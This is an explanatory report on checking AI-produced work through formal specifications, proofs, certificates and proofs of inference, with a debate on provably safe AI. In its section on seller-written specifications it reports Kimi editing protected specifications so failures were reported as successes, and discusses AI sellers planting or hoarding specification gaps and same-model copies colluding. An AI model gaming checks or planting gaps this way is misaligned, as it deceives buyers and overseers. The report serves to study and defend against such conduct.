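The last method is to prove consequences that should obviously hold, as Theo did with its new definitions. A good sorting specification should imply that the output is as long as the input, which doesn't follow from requiring only that the output be in order. A more general test is to prove that the specification allows at most one output for each input. The buyer should also ask for a program that meets the specification, because contradictory requirements imply anything and would pass all these tests.

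### How good are AI-written specifications?

The best test so far is CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with a plain-language description and a human-written specification in Lean. An AI system must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the human one. It must also write a program and prove the program correct. When CLEVER's creators first tested AI systems in 2025, none completed all these steps for more than one problem.

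Sosso and colleagues ran three newer systems in a study first released in May 2026 and found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong. They sent their findings to CLEVER's creators, who accepted all of them.

Of the 80 specifications, 48 had notation errors. The most common was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "the input is positive and the output is its square root" is false whenever the input is negative, so no program can meet it for every input. Others lacked parentheses. In 21 of the 80, the writer misread the problem. The AI systems' specifications rarely had notation errors. When Claude's were wrong, they usually left out a requirement.

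In the results table, a specification is "valid" if it is a defensible reading of the description, and "accepted" if the system proved it equivalent to the human-written one. A system gets credit if any of its attempts succeeded, and Claude had an extra attempt on problems where it had not yet matched the human version.

| System | Valid specifications (161 problems) | Accepted (80 problems with a sound human specification) | Program proved against a sound human specification (78) | Program proved against the system's own valid specification (157) |
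|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 81.3% | 89.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 72.5% | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 55.0% | 67.9% | 75.2% |

Claude's 98.8% and 81.3% cover different sets of problems. The 81.3% is for the 80 problems with a sound human specification. Claude wrote a valid specification for 78 of them, and 65 of those were accepted. In the 13 cases where Claude's specification was valid but not accepted, Claude and the human had read the problem description differently, and both readings were defensible. For example, one problem asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy, but it is unclear whether a single-digit month is allowed. Most disagreements concerned unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a negative number.

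Sosso and colleagues tried to close this gap by having Claude write specifications for up to four readings of each problem it had not yet matched. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it produced matched the human version. So a buyer can't rely on an AI system to include the right meaning among those it lists, and someone still has to answer the question about the single-digit month.

The 98.8% figure may be slightly too high because it depends on Claude's own judgement of which readings are defensible, though the researchers inspected its reasoning and found it sound. The functions are also short, self-contained and described in writing, while most software is none of these.

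The experiment also found that trying to prove a program correct exposes a bad specification only about half the time. For 34 of the 81 flawed specifications, Claude wrote a program that met the specification and proved it correct. These included 13 of the 17 specifications that were too weak and 21 of the other 64. A specification that is too strict tends to block the proof and attract attention, but one that is too weak makes the proof easier, so a dishonest seller would choose a weak one.

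Comparing independent specifications worked much better. Across all runs of the three systems, only seven equivalence proofs succeeded on flawed problems. In three of them, the AI had repeated the human's mistake. Two relied on a faulty definition that came with the problem, and two compared specifications that no program could meet, which made them trivially equivalent. GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them also flagged 77 of the 81 problems where Claude's runs had revealed a flaw. That is a strong reason to have models from different companies review a specification.

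### Definitions that Lean accepts

Larger projects need definitions that build on one another, and a mistake in one can affect those that depend on it. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, had AI agents formalize a logic textbook. One of the textbook's rules lets a proof conclude that a statement holds for every *x* if it holds for a *y* that the proof has assumed nothing about. The agent left out the condition on *y*, which the textbook gives at the end of a long definition, along with a second condition that stops variables from changing their meaning. Without the first condition, a proof can assume that *y* is even and conclude that every number is even.

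Lean accepted the faulty rule because it was part of a well-formed definition of a logic, although not the logic in the book. The error came to light when agents tried to prove a later theorem and kept failing on the cases that involved this rule. They couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, and a human expert had to trace the failure to the rule. In other cases, agents worked around a false statement instead of correcting it, and people had to undo everything built on it.

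Human experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. At the salary assumed earlier, their time cost $100,000, or about $300 for each of the 327 textbook items in the finished benchmark. Gloeckle's project paid about the same for each statement its agents formalized and proved. If this is typical, making sure the statements are right can cost as much as formalizing and proving them.

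Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, looked for similar problems in their own work. Their agents formalized part of a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. They produced complete proofs for 84 of its 175 statements, and the code contained no placeholders or unnecessary axioms. Yet some of the formal statements were weaker than the book's:

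- One definition in the book introduces three quantities, and the Lean version defined only one of them.
- Several theorems had extra assumptions that the book doesn't make, such as a bound on the size of a matrix.
- The book states one theorem for matrices of every size *n*. The agents proved seven separate theorems, for *n* = 1 to 7.

To find these cases, Meek and colleagues asked one AI model to compare each Lean statement with the book. The same model also translated each statement back into English from the Lean alone, and a model from a different company compared the translation with the book. Two of the researchers then regraded 20 of the first model's verdicts and agreed with all ten approvals and eight of the ten objections. The sample is small, but it suggests that an AI reviewer can find most such errors with little human effort, though with some false alarms. Meek and colleagues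 also found unfaithful statements in the published output of other formalization systems, including the one Gloeckle's team built.

The evidence is weaker for whole systems than for functions and textbook theorems. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar at which researchers found that they didn't agree on what a specification is. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed described asking both people and AI agents to design adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed documents but settled details too early and lost track of the context. He called the results "specifictions" and concluded that nobody can reliably leave this work to AI agents without human oversight. Newer models may do better, but a drone's purpose is much harder to state precisely than a CLEVER problem's.

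### Requirements nobody wrote down

The person ordering a new program can be asked what it should do, but there may be nobody to ask about an old one. In *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, Max von Hippel calls it foolish to pay for AI-generated, Lean-verified replacements for popular open-source programs. The requirements for those programs are scattered through decades of emails, bug reports and social media posts, and an AI agent working from the code would miss them. Even the people who operate a program may not know everything it does or is meant to do.

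Chlipala replied that recovering these requirements won't matter much in the long term. If one proof covers a whole system, only the outermost specification has to be right, because mistakes in the specifications of internal parts can't affect the result. For example, a mistake in the definition of C can't affect the result if the proof covers both the program and its verified compiler. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, he concludes, counterintuitively, that specifications get easier to write as the proof covers more.

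Chlipala gives the example of a nuclear power plant whose control software is decades old. The engineers who understood it have gone, so reconstructing its requirements would be risky. He expects AI to redesign the whole plant instead, around the simpler goal of producing electricity safely. He thinks companies will simplify more and more of their activities in this way, because vague requirements will keep them from benefiting from automation.

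This argument is convincing when the outer goal is simple. But "safely" may need a longer specification than the old control software did, because it covers radiation, failing pumps and tired operators. A payroll system has to comply with the law and a set of employment contracts, and redesigning the software can't simplify those. One commenter under *Rewrite all the code all the time* objects that someone has to maintain these simplified pockets while the rest of the world becomes more convoluted.

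The two are also talking about different periods. Von Hippel wants to protect banks and hospitals from AI-assisted attacks that he expects soon, while Chlipala is describing what he expects software to become in the long run. Until somebody replaces the old systems, their owners need to know which behaviour to preserve.

Another commenter in that discussion suggests choosing a property that is easy to state. Few people could specify all of Linux, but it is easy to specify a sandbox, an area where programs cannot write to files outside it. Someone could patch Linux until it provably provides such a sandbox, without having to specify the rest of its behaviour. The commenter points out that the proof would need a complete machine-readable model of the hardware, which nobody has released for any processor in production use. Even with such a proof, a payroll program running in the sandbox could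 still pay people the wrong amounts.

*Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes how Amazon rebuilt the system that decides who may access data in its cloud. Engineers wrote a specification and a verified replacement, then compared the replacement's behaviour with the old system's on 10^15 samples from real use. This is a practical way to find requirements that nobody wrote down, but it finds only those that affect requests customers actually make. It can't distinguish behaviour that customers need from old mistakes, and few companies have 10^15 samples. It could also miss a flaw that appears only in requests no customer has sent, which an attacker would look for.

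### When the seller writes the specification

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may get a false sense of security when AI writes the specifications, according to Inc. Russia. This can happen even if the AI is not deceptive. If one model misreads "remove duplicates" and then writes the specification, the program and the proof, all three will be consistent, and the proof will pass its check even though the program does the wrong thing.

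With a seller of unknown motives, the risk is much greater. In the first section's example, a strategic producer who exploited gaps that others had left raised *q*, the chance that accepted work fails the buyer, to 10%. A producer who also writes the specification can plant a gap every time and use it every time. If the buyer's review catches a share *d* of planted gaps, then

*q* = 1 − *d*.

The buyer would have to catch nine out of ten planted gaps just to get back to 10%. A dishonest seller could also make a planted gap look like the extra assumptions in the numerical analysis project, which were apparently innocent.

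The buyer can let the seller draft the specification but has to approve its meaning. That includes choosing between defensible readings, deciding what the program may do besides producing its output, and reading every definition that doesn't come from a trusted library. If the specification is too long for the buyer or an independent reviewer to understand, the buyer shouldn't treat the proof as a reason to pay.

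The buyer must also prevent the seller from changing the approved text. In early runs of the CLEVER study, Kimi often changed parts of the file that it wasn't allowed to edit. It added assumptions to theorems and rewrote fixed specifications, and some of these changes caused failures to be reported as successes. Sosso and colleagues had to add a check that restored the original text. Comparator protects a buyer's theorem in a similar way.

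The buyer should keep some of the tests secret. If the seller knows which examples and broken programs the buyer will use, it can write a specification that handles those and fails on others. For the same reason, the buyer should choose the model that translates the specification back into plain language, preferably one from a company other than the seller.

Chlipala's *Rewrite all the code all the time* presents a thought experiment in which a government gives each software project to two contractors who are bitter competitors. One writes the specification and the other writes any program that meets it. The first contractor has to assume that the second will read every line as uncharitably as possible, and so leaves no loopholes. This depends on the rivalry being real. If both contractors use copies of the same AI model, one copy could leave a gap that the other would recognise.

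A buyer can also offer a reward for finding a gap in the specification, demonstrated by a program that provably meets it but does something the buyer would reject. The buyer doesn't need to trust whoever claims the reward, because the kernel checks the proof and the buyer can run the program to see what it does. For the first sorting specification, a program that always returns an empty list would earn the reward. An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence that there are no gaps than a claimed one is that a gap exists, because a system that has found a gap may save it for a later contract where it expects to gain more.

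## Which fields beyond mathematics and ordinary software could become cheap to check?

After mathematics and software, the fields most likely to become easy to check are those that already have exact specifications. Chip designers already write their designs in formal languages, and some calculations have answers that anyone can confirm with simple arithmetic. Fields that deal with the physical world are harder to check, because a proof about a physical system is only as reliable as the mathematical model behind it.

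### Chip design

Engineers write code that specifies how a chip's stored values change at each tick of its clock. Software turns this code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout for the factory. If a bug reaches the factory, the company may have to make the chip again, so companies spend heavily on catching bugs early. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes 60–70% of the cost and schedule of developing a chip. If verification became free, the cost of development would fall by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3.

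Most of this work is simulation, in which engineers feed chosen or random inputs to a simulated chip and compare its outputs with the expected ones. As with ordinary software, such tests reach only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Chip companies therefore also use formal methods, mainly these two:

- Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a design behave in the same way, such as the engineers' code and the network of gates made from it. The earlier version serves as the specification, as it does when AI translates an old program.
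- Model checking proves that a design always obeys a stated rule, or assertion, such as "every request gets a reply within three clock cycles".

Chip designs are hard to check completely because a design with *n* bits of storage can have up to 2^*n* states, so ten more bits can multiply the number of states by 1,024. Engineers therefore use formal methods on some parts of a chip and simulate the rest. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both formal methods and testing, doubts that AI will fundamentally change the limits of automatic checkers, because it can't reduce the number of states. He is much more hopeful about proof assistants, where an AI system can find an argument that covers all the states without exploring them.

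Assertions can leave the same gaps as software specifications. A circuit that sends replies constantly, even without a request, obeys the rule about three clock cycles. Zheng and colleagues also describe an AI system that tried to repair 30 planted bugs in parts of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. It fixed 25 of them. The other five involved wrong constants, which it couldn't correct because the specifications didn't give the right values.

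Commercial equivalence checkers also need scrutiny, because companies rely on their results to approve designs. Donaldson and his colleagues found bugs in several of them by generating designs whose correct behaviour they knew in advance. Some of the bugs allowed a checker to "prove" two different designs equivalent. The vendors have since fixed the bugs.

The easiest chip design to buy from an untrusted seller is therefore a smaller or faster version of a circuit the buyer already has. For a new processor, the buyer needs an exact version of the manual that defines its instructions. Even then, a proof about the design doesn't show that the factory followed that design.

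### The software that runs AI models

Donaldson considers inference software, which runs a trained AI model to produce a reply, an unusually good target for verification because it has a clean specification. A language model computes the next token as a mathematical function of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the text so far. A simple program that computes this function can define the correct output for a more complicated program.

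The programs that companies use are complicated because they have to be fast. A simple server would reread the whole text before writing each new token, so a text of 1,000 tokens would require processing 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens. A faster server stores its intermediate results so that it processes each token only once. It may also reuse results when two requests begin with the same words, and it handles many customers' requests together. A mistake in any of this could change a reply or expose one customer's data to another.

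Donaldson's Keystone project, a collaboration between Imperial and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to prove that an optimized server computes the same function as a simple one. It has only recently begun.

Rounding will make the proof harder. Computers round the results of most decimal arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A fast server may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. Even a tiny difference in the result can change a token and everything after it. The Keystone team will probably have to fix the order of the additions or prove that the error stays within an agreed limit.

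If Keystone succeeds, customers could use the same specification to buy faster servers from any seller. Demand probably exists, since RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends formal methods for the most critical parts of data centres that must withstand attacks by foreign states.

### Proof that a computation really ran

A customer who sends a prompt to an AI company can't see which program produced the reply. The company could prove its server correct and still answer with a cheaper model. A cryptographic proof of computation can rule this out, and the same technique works for any exactly specified computation.

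It relies on the fact that a random check of a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Most of the work of running a language model is multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. Suppose a seller claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*. The buyer picks a random list of numbers, *r*, and checks whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the seller claims the last number is 51. With *r* = (1, 2), the left side is (63, 143) and the right side is (63, 145), so the buyer catches the error. If the buyer chooses *r* from a large enough range, a wrong product almost never passes. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication the usual way takes about 69 billion small multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

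A full proof system applies this idea to every step of the computation and can keep the weights secret. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. For each reply, it also commits to the intermediate results and derives the random checks from those commitments, so it can't adjust the results to suit the checks.

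FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with partners at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, does this for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second, so it takes about nine seconds to prove the same number.

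*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival system for smaller models with public weights. The table compares its figures with those for FlashProve in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The two overheads aren't directly comparable because each team measured its system against different software.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
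| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Time to produce a proof, compared with running the model | 72–94 times as long | 41–50 times as long |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

A customer has to check what each proof covers. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof covers, by default, only the single token the model ranks highest after a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices between likely words.

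Both systems also avoid the rounding problem by replacing the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, but this version doesn't always give the same answer. FlashProve's version and the ordinary one ranked different tokens first at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If such differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 tries, even at the lower rate. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top-ranked token of Ticong's whole-number model at every position. A provider that wants to give exact proofs therefore has to serve the whole-number version.

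Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this is not the model customers normally use, and proposes checking random samples of the ordinary computation while allowing for rounding. If half of the computation is bad, the chance that *k* samples all miss it is (1/2)^*k*. Song wants a cheating provider to have at most a 2^−40 chance of success overall, even if it secretly tries 2^64 times. Each try can then have at most a 2^−104 chance, which requires 104 samples, and Song uses 105 from each of three parts of the work. This takes less computation than proving everything, but with these settings a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 691 samples from each part.

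Trusting a FlashProve proof requires trusting more than the cryptography. Its developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, and they wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by that theorem. This verifier agreed with the faster C++ one on every test proof. But they warn that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match, and somebody has to read the Lean statements to find out. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work of formalizing a cryptographic protocol went into its statements and definitions, and the company warns that such a protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean. The program whose run is being proved may also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) exploited since-patched flaws in a Google program to get a valid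 proof of a false result.

Proving a reply costs 72 times as much as running the model, so few customers would pay for a proof of every reply. They could ask for proofs of a random 1% after the replies have arrived, which would add about 72% to the cost. A provider that always used the wrong model would then escape detection over 500 replies only about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007). But a provider that tampered with a single important reply would escape 99% of the time, so a customer who fears sabotage would need a proof of every reply that matters.

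Such a customer can buy the computation itself on delivery, such as a long simulation or a safety test run on a particular model. The proof doesn't show that the simulation is realistic or that the model's reply is true.

### Calculations that carry their own certificate

For some calculations, a seller can prove the answer is right by adding a few extra numbers, which the buyer can check without cryptography. Linear programming, a standard method of planning with limited resources, is the best example.

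Suppose a workshop makes *x* tables and *y* shelves a day. Each table earns $40 and each shelf $30. A table takes one hour of sawing and two of assembly, while a shelf takes one hour of each. The workshop has 10 hours of sawing and 16 of assembly available, so the problem is to make 40*x* + 30*y* as large as possible when

*x* + *y* ≤ 10 and 2*x* + *y* ≤ 16,

and neither *x* nor *y* is negative. An AI system recommends six tables and four shelves. The buyer can easily confirm that this plan uses exactly the available hours and earns $360, but not yet that it is the best plan.

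The system also supplies two numbers, 20 and 10. The buyer multiplies the sawing limit by 20 and the assembly limit by 10, then adds them:

20(*x* + *y*) + 10(2*x* + *y*) ≤ 20 × 10 + 10 × 16

40*x* + 30*y* ≤ 360

The left side is now the workshop's earnings, so no plan can earn more than $360. The two multipliers solve the "dual" problem of finding the lowest upper limit that can be proved this way. They also give the value of a little extra time, which is $20 an hour for sawing and $10 an hour for assembly.

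The same check works with millions of quantities. If a linear program has a best solution, it also has a set of multipliers that proves the solution is best, so an honest seller can always supply one. A seller can't pass off a worse plan as optimal, because the plan's earnings would fall short of the proved limit. The buyer only has to multiply and add to check the answer, however the seller found it.

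Certificates become longer when the quantities have to be whole numbers, as with aircraft or staff. Suppose a firm wants to run as many trucks as possible, but each truck needs two drivers and only one driver is available. The multipliers prove a limit of half a truck, but the firm can't actually run any. For larger problems, the seller may have to divide the possibilities into an enormous number of cases and prove a limit for each. A solver's proof that a logical puzzle has no solution can also be extremely long, even though a solution would be quick to check.

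Airlines, freight companies and electricity networks all have planning problems of this type, so much of this work could soon become verifiable. The obstacle is again the specification. If it leaves out that the saw breaks down every afternoon, or that customers want only three tables, the plan will be the best one for a problem that differs from the real one.

### Physics problems with definite answers

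Theoretical physicists often have to work out what an accepted theory implies in a particular case, and the result may be a single number. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for 50 unpublished problems of this kind, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. When an answer was a formula, the researchers gave specific values to put into it so that a computer could compare the resulting numbers. For example, one expert asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material, and the researchers added the axions' mass and speed and the properties of the material.

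OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web access, solved 49 of the problems at an average cost of less than $3. That count includes several answers that the researchers first marked wrong because they didn't match the answer key. The researchers then consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right in every case. Two other problems did not specify a convention, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

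As sellers become more accurate, the key is more likely to be wrong when it disagrees with a seller. Suppose a seller is right 98% of the time and the key 95% of the time, independently. The seller is right and the key wrong in 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of cases, while the reverse happens in 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%. When exactly one is wrong, it is the key 72% of the time. A buyer who always sides with the key would then often refuse to pay for good work, but one who accepts every objection would end up paying dishonest sellers. A seller who disputes the key should therefore have to identify the exact step where the key is wrong.

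Real research usually has no answer key, because the buyer doesn't know the answer. The buyer could ask another AI system to repeat the calculation, but different models can make the same mistake. In one problem about a four-dimensional universe, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas that hold only in five dimensions. Without web access, these two models and DeepSeek all calculated lengths where the problem called for areas.

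Some answers are easier to check than to find, even without an answer key. A buyer can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. A purely mathematical derivation could also become a formal proof if someone first states the physical assumptions exactly.

That would still cover only a late stage of research, and the earlier choices have no answer key. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists must first construct a theory, choose a good question and turn it into a concrete calculation. They have found that agents tend to suggest problems about uninteresting details and are not good at switching to an easier problem when the first is too hard.

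### Power grids and other physical systems

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds Keystone, wants to extend formal proof to physical systems such as power grids and medical devices. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with the larger goal of helping to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says timely international agreement on this now looks less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Because AI had progressed faster than expected, ARIA also moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof.

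A proof in this programme has three ingredients. A model describes how the system behaves, a specification sets out what must or must not happen, and a certificate shows that the model meets the specification. Suppose a controller has to keep a power grid's frequency within 0.1 Hz of 50 Hz. Let *x*ₜ be the difference from 50 Hz after *t* seconds, and suppose that engineers model the grid and its controller as

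*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.8*x*ₜ + *w*ₜ,

where *w*ₜ is the effect of sudden changes in supply and demand and is never larger than 0.02 Hz in either direction. If the frequency is within 0.1 Hz of its target now, then a second later it is off by at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.1 Hz. By the same kind of induction as in the sorting proof, a grid that starts within the limit stays there forever.

Here the certificate is just the range from −0.1 to 0.1. A real grid has thousands of interacting quantities, and people may be unable to find a safe region for all of them. The goal of Ammann's programme is for AI to search for certificates, some of which could be neural networks, while a small trusted program checks them. As with the workshop's multipliers, a certificate should be far easier to check than to find.

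Now suppose a storm disconnects a power station and *w*ₜ reaches 0.05 Hz. The frequency could then be off by 0.13 Hz, even though the proof is correct. This difference between the model and the real grid is an example of the model gap. No proof about the model can close it, and researchers disagree about how much such guarantees can ever achieve in the physical world.

A monitor can reduce the danger by comparing each measurement with the model's prediction and handing control to a simpler backup controller when the two differ by more than 0.02 Hz. Ammann envisages proofs about the main controller, monitor and backup combined. But the monitor reacts only after something unexpected has happened, and the proof about the backup also depends on a model.

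If the seller supplies the model, a dishonest seller can knowingly set the limit for *w*ₜ too low. The buyer should base that limit on their own measurements and add a margin for rare events. Once the buyer has a good model of the grid, they can use it to check any seller's controller. They also need evidence that the controller running on the grid is the one in the proof, which verified compilers and proofs of computation could help provide.

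ARIA's best precedent is HACMS, an American military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a helicopter. The proofs were about software, so they didn't require a model of how the helicopter flies. Ammann expects that proofs about scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, will need to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A checker might confirm that an epidemic model never counts a patient as both infected and recovered at once, but only data from real patients can show whether the disease spreads as the model assumes.

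## Which kinds of work will probably stay hard to check?

Better provers can't make a model of an epidemic or a power grid more accurate, and an uncertain model is only one of the reasons why work can resist cheap checking. There are at least four:

- People don't agree on what would count as success. A company that orders a strategy for the next decade can't write down what a good one must satisfy, and neither can a laboratory that wants a clearer concept of honesty in AI systems.
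- Success depends on facts about the world that nobody knows well enough. "This drug prevents heart attacks and doesn't damage the liver" is a clear requirement, but no model of the body is accurate enough to prove it.
- The value of the work shows only years later, as with a forecast for 2035 or a pension reform.
- The value lies in what people come to understand. A correct answer that nobody can follow is of little use to someone who wanted to know why it is correct.

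A new school curriculum has all four problems. Parents and teachers disagree about its aims, nobody can predict exactly how children will respond, the results take years to appear, and its purpose is to help children understand.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Sceptics of formal verification sometimes also cite Rice's theorem, published in 1953, as a mathematical obstacle. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property of behaviour concerns what a program does, not how its code is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Sorts every list correctly" is an example.

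No procedure can always tell whether a program sorts every list correctly. If one existed, it could also be used to tell whether any program *P* eventually finishes. Someone could write a program *Q* that runs *P*, throws away the result, and then sorts its list in the ordinary way. *Q* sorts correctly if *P* finishes and never gets as far as sorting if *P* runs forever, so checking *Q* would reveal whether *P* finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can reveal this for every program, because someone could write a program that applies the procedure to itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. A similar argument works for any other non-trivial property.

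A buyer needs only a proof about one program, not such a procedure. The seller can write that program so that it is easy to verify, for example with loops that obviously end. A checker for sorting programs has to reject some correct ones, because they have no proof, but it never has to accept a wrong one. Steve Omohundro, a researcher who advocates provably safe AI, tells critics that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software if they design their systems for verification.

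The theorem still matters for software that nobody designed that way. For example, a short program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and crash when it finds one. Proving that this program never crashes means proving Goldbach's conjecture. A more practical case is an AI agent that writes and runs new code as it works. No procedure can correctly sort every program the agent might write into safe and unsafe, but the agent's owner can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof of safety.

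Trained neural networks are hard to verify for a different reason. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a network that performs a fixed number of steps, since someone could in principle try every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for formal tools to handle usefully.

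The physicist Max Tegmark is more optimistic. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated system that studied a small network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program that does the same, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. That proof is about the Python program, and Tegmark calls it a toy example. Omohundro agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that proofs about the weights of models like those behind chatbots are unlikely to be practical, and would rather check what such a model tries to do.

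### The dispute over provably safe machines

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed that people could control even a hostile superhuman AI by letting it act only through systems with proofs of safety. Computer chips would run only software that carried its own proof, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would also need a proof to operate. This approach is attractive because no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and a program that checks proofs can be very simple. A checker for the proof language Metamath fits into 300 lines of Python.

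They also argued that nothing else would be good enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find it. The argument is correct for a machine that somebody has described exactly. But a kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, so a proof may exist but be far too long to write down. The theorem also can't establish that the description fits the machine.

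Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on that last problem. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that internal bugs wouldn't make the rover's software fail. The guarantee didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from roughly 50% to 40%.

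Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson's example of the state of the art in 2022 is a simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen because it was unusually simple. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may do its damage over years. A simulation would also need data about the body it starts from. Google's scientists needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a brain, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson thinks society is even harder to model. Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms people depends on who repeats it and where, and even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it out of context.

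Hatfield-Dodds objected in particular to the proposal that DNA synthesis machines must prove each sequence is safe for humans before making it. Someone would first have to know what every sequence does in the body, and biologists don't yet know what all of the DNA in humans does. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, as well as quantum chemistry. Even after proving safety within a world model, someone still has to show that the model is right. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing the specific dangers and working out how to prevent each one.

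Omohundro replied that the proposal was never to have a machine judge which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list *L* of permitted sequences, and the machine would have to satisfy this rule:

For every sequence *s*, the machine makes *s* only if *s* is in *L*.

The rule doesn't involve biology, so proving that the control software obeys it is well within reach of 2026 methods. Biology matters in compiling the list *L*, which the board has to do by ordinary expert judgement. There are about 10^60 different DNA sequences of just 100 letters, so a researcher's new design usually won't be on the list. The researcher will then have to wait for the board's decision, and no proof can show that the decision is correct.

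The list makes Omohundro's version defensible, but the 2023 paper went further. It described AI systems for biochemical design that would produce only what was "provably safe for humans", so Hatfield-Dodds didn't misread it. A commenter under Dickson's post points out that a later paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, gives the more modest example of synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. That rule also depends on a list, so it doesn't cover pathogens that nobody has listed.

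Omohundro replies more broadly that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that every branch of engineering has tested models and design rules. This is a good answer for bridges and computer chips, but engineers find most of those rules by experiment and add safety margins for what they don't understand. Nobody has comparable rules for predicting whether a new molecule will harm a patient, and knowing the laws of particle physics doesn't help much because no computer can apply them to a whole body.

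Events since then have supported Tegmark and Omohundro on proof and their critics on almost everything else. In 2023 they said the two really hard steps were writing verified code and finding its proof, and AI has since made both much easier. They also said that people can check a proof without trusting the AI system that wrote it, which is now working practice in Lean. But their claim that people can precisely model physical and social systems has gained hardly any support.

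One of Dickson's objections was that someone who receives a proof about a chatbot can't know whether the proof describes the system they're connected to. This objection no longer fully holds, because FlashProve can prove which model produced a reply, at least for a whole-number version of the model, though it can't prove that the reply is harmless. The objection still holds for physical machines, because a buyer would have to take the machine apart to rule out a hidden backdoor.

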